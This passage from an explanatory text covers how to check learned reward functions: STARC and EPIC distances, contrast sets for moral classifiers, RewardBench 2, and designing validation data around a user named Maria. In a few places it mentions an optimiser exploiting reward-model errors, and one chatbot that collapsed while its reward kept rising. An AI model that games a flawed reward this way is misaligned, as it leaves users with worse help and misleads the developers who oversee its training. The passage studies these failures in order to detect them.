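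*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances between reward functions, called Standardised Reward Comparison, for a given environment. These distances ignore how the reward for an action varies with its outcome, as long as the average stays the same. A STARC distance is 0 exactly when both reward functions rank all policies in that environment in the same order.

In the ferry example, the learner's shaped rewards ranked every policy correctly before the new pier opened, so their STARC distance from the true rewards was 0. After it opened, the learner ranked the bus above the ferry, so the distance was greater than 0. EPIC could have detected the problem before the pier opened if its transitions had included a ferry that goes straight to Maria's street.

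Both distances limit regret. EPIC's bound applies to the best policies for the two reward functions, but it grows with the numerical size of the true rewards, which shaping can inflate. Skalse and colleagues prove a tighter result for any two policies where the learned function rates the second at least as high as the first:

true loss from switching to the second policy ≤ U × (best true return − worst true return) × distance

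where U is a constant. They also prove a matching lower bound, so a small STARC distance is both necessary and sufficient for the worst-case regret to be small. In tests on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, EPIC had a correlation of 0.78 with regret, and the comparable STARC distance had a correlation of 0.86. Estimates can be poor in larger environments. For a simulated robot arm, two reward functions with a true distance of 0 had an estimated distance of 0.90, against 1.71 for exact opposites.

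Both distances can reveal errors in a learned function, although measuring how far it is from Maria's values would require her true function. Both satisfy the triangle inequality, so if two functions learned from her data are 0.4 apart, at least one must be 0.2 or more from the true function. Gleave and colleagues suggest that when different methods and datasets produce similar functions, those functions are more likely to be right. This agreement is weaker evidence, because the methods could all share the same wrong assumption about how people choose.

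### Small changes that should matter

Test questions often resemble the training questions so closely that a model can do well by relying on superficial patterns. A contrast set, made by slightly editing existing questions, checks for this. *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling* (Fitzgerald, 2024) tested classifiers trained on Moral Stories, a dataset of short stories in which people follow or break a social norm in everyday situations. The classifiers' initial accuracy was 99.8 per cent.

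| Change to the story | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.8% |
| Pairing the story with a misleading norm | 98.8% |
| Adding words that hint at a verdict | 77% |
| Changing a few words so that the right verdict changes | as low as 51% |

In the worst case, the classifier scored 51 per cent, about what guessing would achieve with two possible verdicts. A classifier that ignored the edits would have kept its original answers and got almost everything wrong, so this score means it changed its verdict correctly for about half of the edits. Edits of three to five words were enough to produce this result.

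A good contrast set also needs edits that should leave the verdict unchanged, since otherwise a model could pass by changing its verdict after every edit. *ProMoral-Bench* (2026) includes both kinds in its 200 pairs. Three of the researchers independently decided whether each edit reversed the verdict. They were unanimous about the edits that shouldn't matter, but deciding whether an edit does matter can itself be a moral judgement, such as whether crushing something underfoot becomes acceptable if it is a mosquito instead of a snail. To check whether a function matches Maria's values, a developer needs her answer, not the researchers'. As the two ratings of the reactor request show, people can also be sensitive to wording, so it makes sense to measure how often Maria changes her verdict when the words change but the meaning doesn't.

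### Reward-model benchmarks

Developers compare reward models for chatbots on public benchmarks. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,865 prompts in six areas: factual accuracy, following precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several correct answers. In most areas, the model has to give the highest score to the one good answer out of four, so guessing would score 25 per cent. The best model in the 2025 results scored 84.1 per cent overall and 66.3 per cent on precise instructions. Models typically scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench.

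For questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, a reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one but should not score red much higher than green. Malik and colleagues chose questions whose answers they could mark as right or wrong, so a high score is weak evidence that a reward model captures what people want when their values differ.

Benchmark scores predict how well a reward model will perform in some uses better than in others. When 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 answers to a prompt, their scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they picked. The link was much weaker when researchers used 17 reward models to train a chatbot by reinforcement learning. Reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 per cent produced similarly good chatbots, but some of the highest-scoring ones did badly because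 they were built from a different language model than the one being trained. Malik and colleagues recommend copying the method used to build a top reward model instead of using the model itself.

A reward model's benchmark scores can be a poor guide to how well a chatbot trained with it will perform. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among the best reward models of 2024, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after training. *R-Align* (2026) compared two reward models with similar scores on three benchmarks, including RewardBench 2. Researchers trained a chatbot with each, and the reward rose steadily in both runs, but only one chatbot improved. The other's performance on general tests, science, programming and following instructions collapsed.

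One reason is that accuracy counts every wrongly ordered pair equally, as it did for the flooded path. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) weights errors by how much harm they would do in training. Its scores usually predicted a chatbot's performance better than plain accuracy did, but sometimes still only weakly. Predicting success for individual users is also hard. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.37 between its ranking of reward models and their results after reinforcement learning. Two alternatives reached 0.14 or less, but 0.37 is still too low for a developer to rely on the benchmark alone.

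### A data set that could validate a value function

A random sample of the training data mostly tests whether a learned value function can predict similar data, so a validation set needs other kinds of data as well.

| Part of the data set | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Whole contexts kept out of the fitting | Whether the function works in new situations |
| Questions repeated days later | How accurate any model could be |
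| Questions with new wording or a different order of options | Whether the answers depend on presentation |
| Small edits, only some of which should change the verdict | Whether the function responds to the right details |
| Changed conditions, such as a closed path | Whether the function ranks the alternatives correctly |
| Situations that the function scores highest | Whether an optimiser would exploit its errors |
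| Several kinds of evidence | Whether the choice model is right |

For Maria, a developer could hold out every journey during a bus strike for testing, instead of a random tenth of her journeys. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* suggests that repeating even a small set of questions would be useful. It also recommends recording who gave each answer and asking several questions about each concept. Repeated questions can't detect whether one person consistently takes "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean comforting.

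The situations that the function scores highest are especially important to check. In the example with 500 routes, a developer would discover the error by asking Maria one question, about the program's top recommendation. After correcting the error, the developer would have to ask about the new top recommendation, and so on.

Using different kinds of evidence can also expose errors that more evidence of the same kind can't. In interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), researchers asked people which facts about a patient should and shouldn't affect who gets a kidney, and also had them choose between pairs of patients. If someone says that a criminal record shouldn't count but chooses as if it does, a developer can ask which they endorse. For Maria, the developer could fit the function to her comparisons, then check whether it predicts the journeys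 she actually takes and how much risk of missing the bus she will accept.

All these tests become less informative once developers use them to choose between functions, because the chosen function may suit only those particular questions. Developers therefore need to hold back some questions until they have settled on a function, and collect new ones each time they retrain it.
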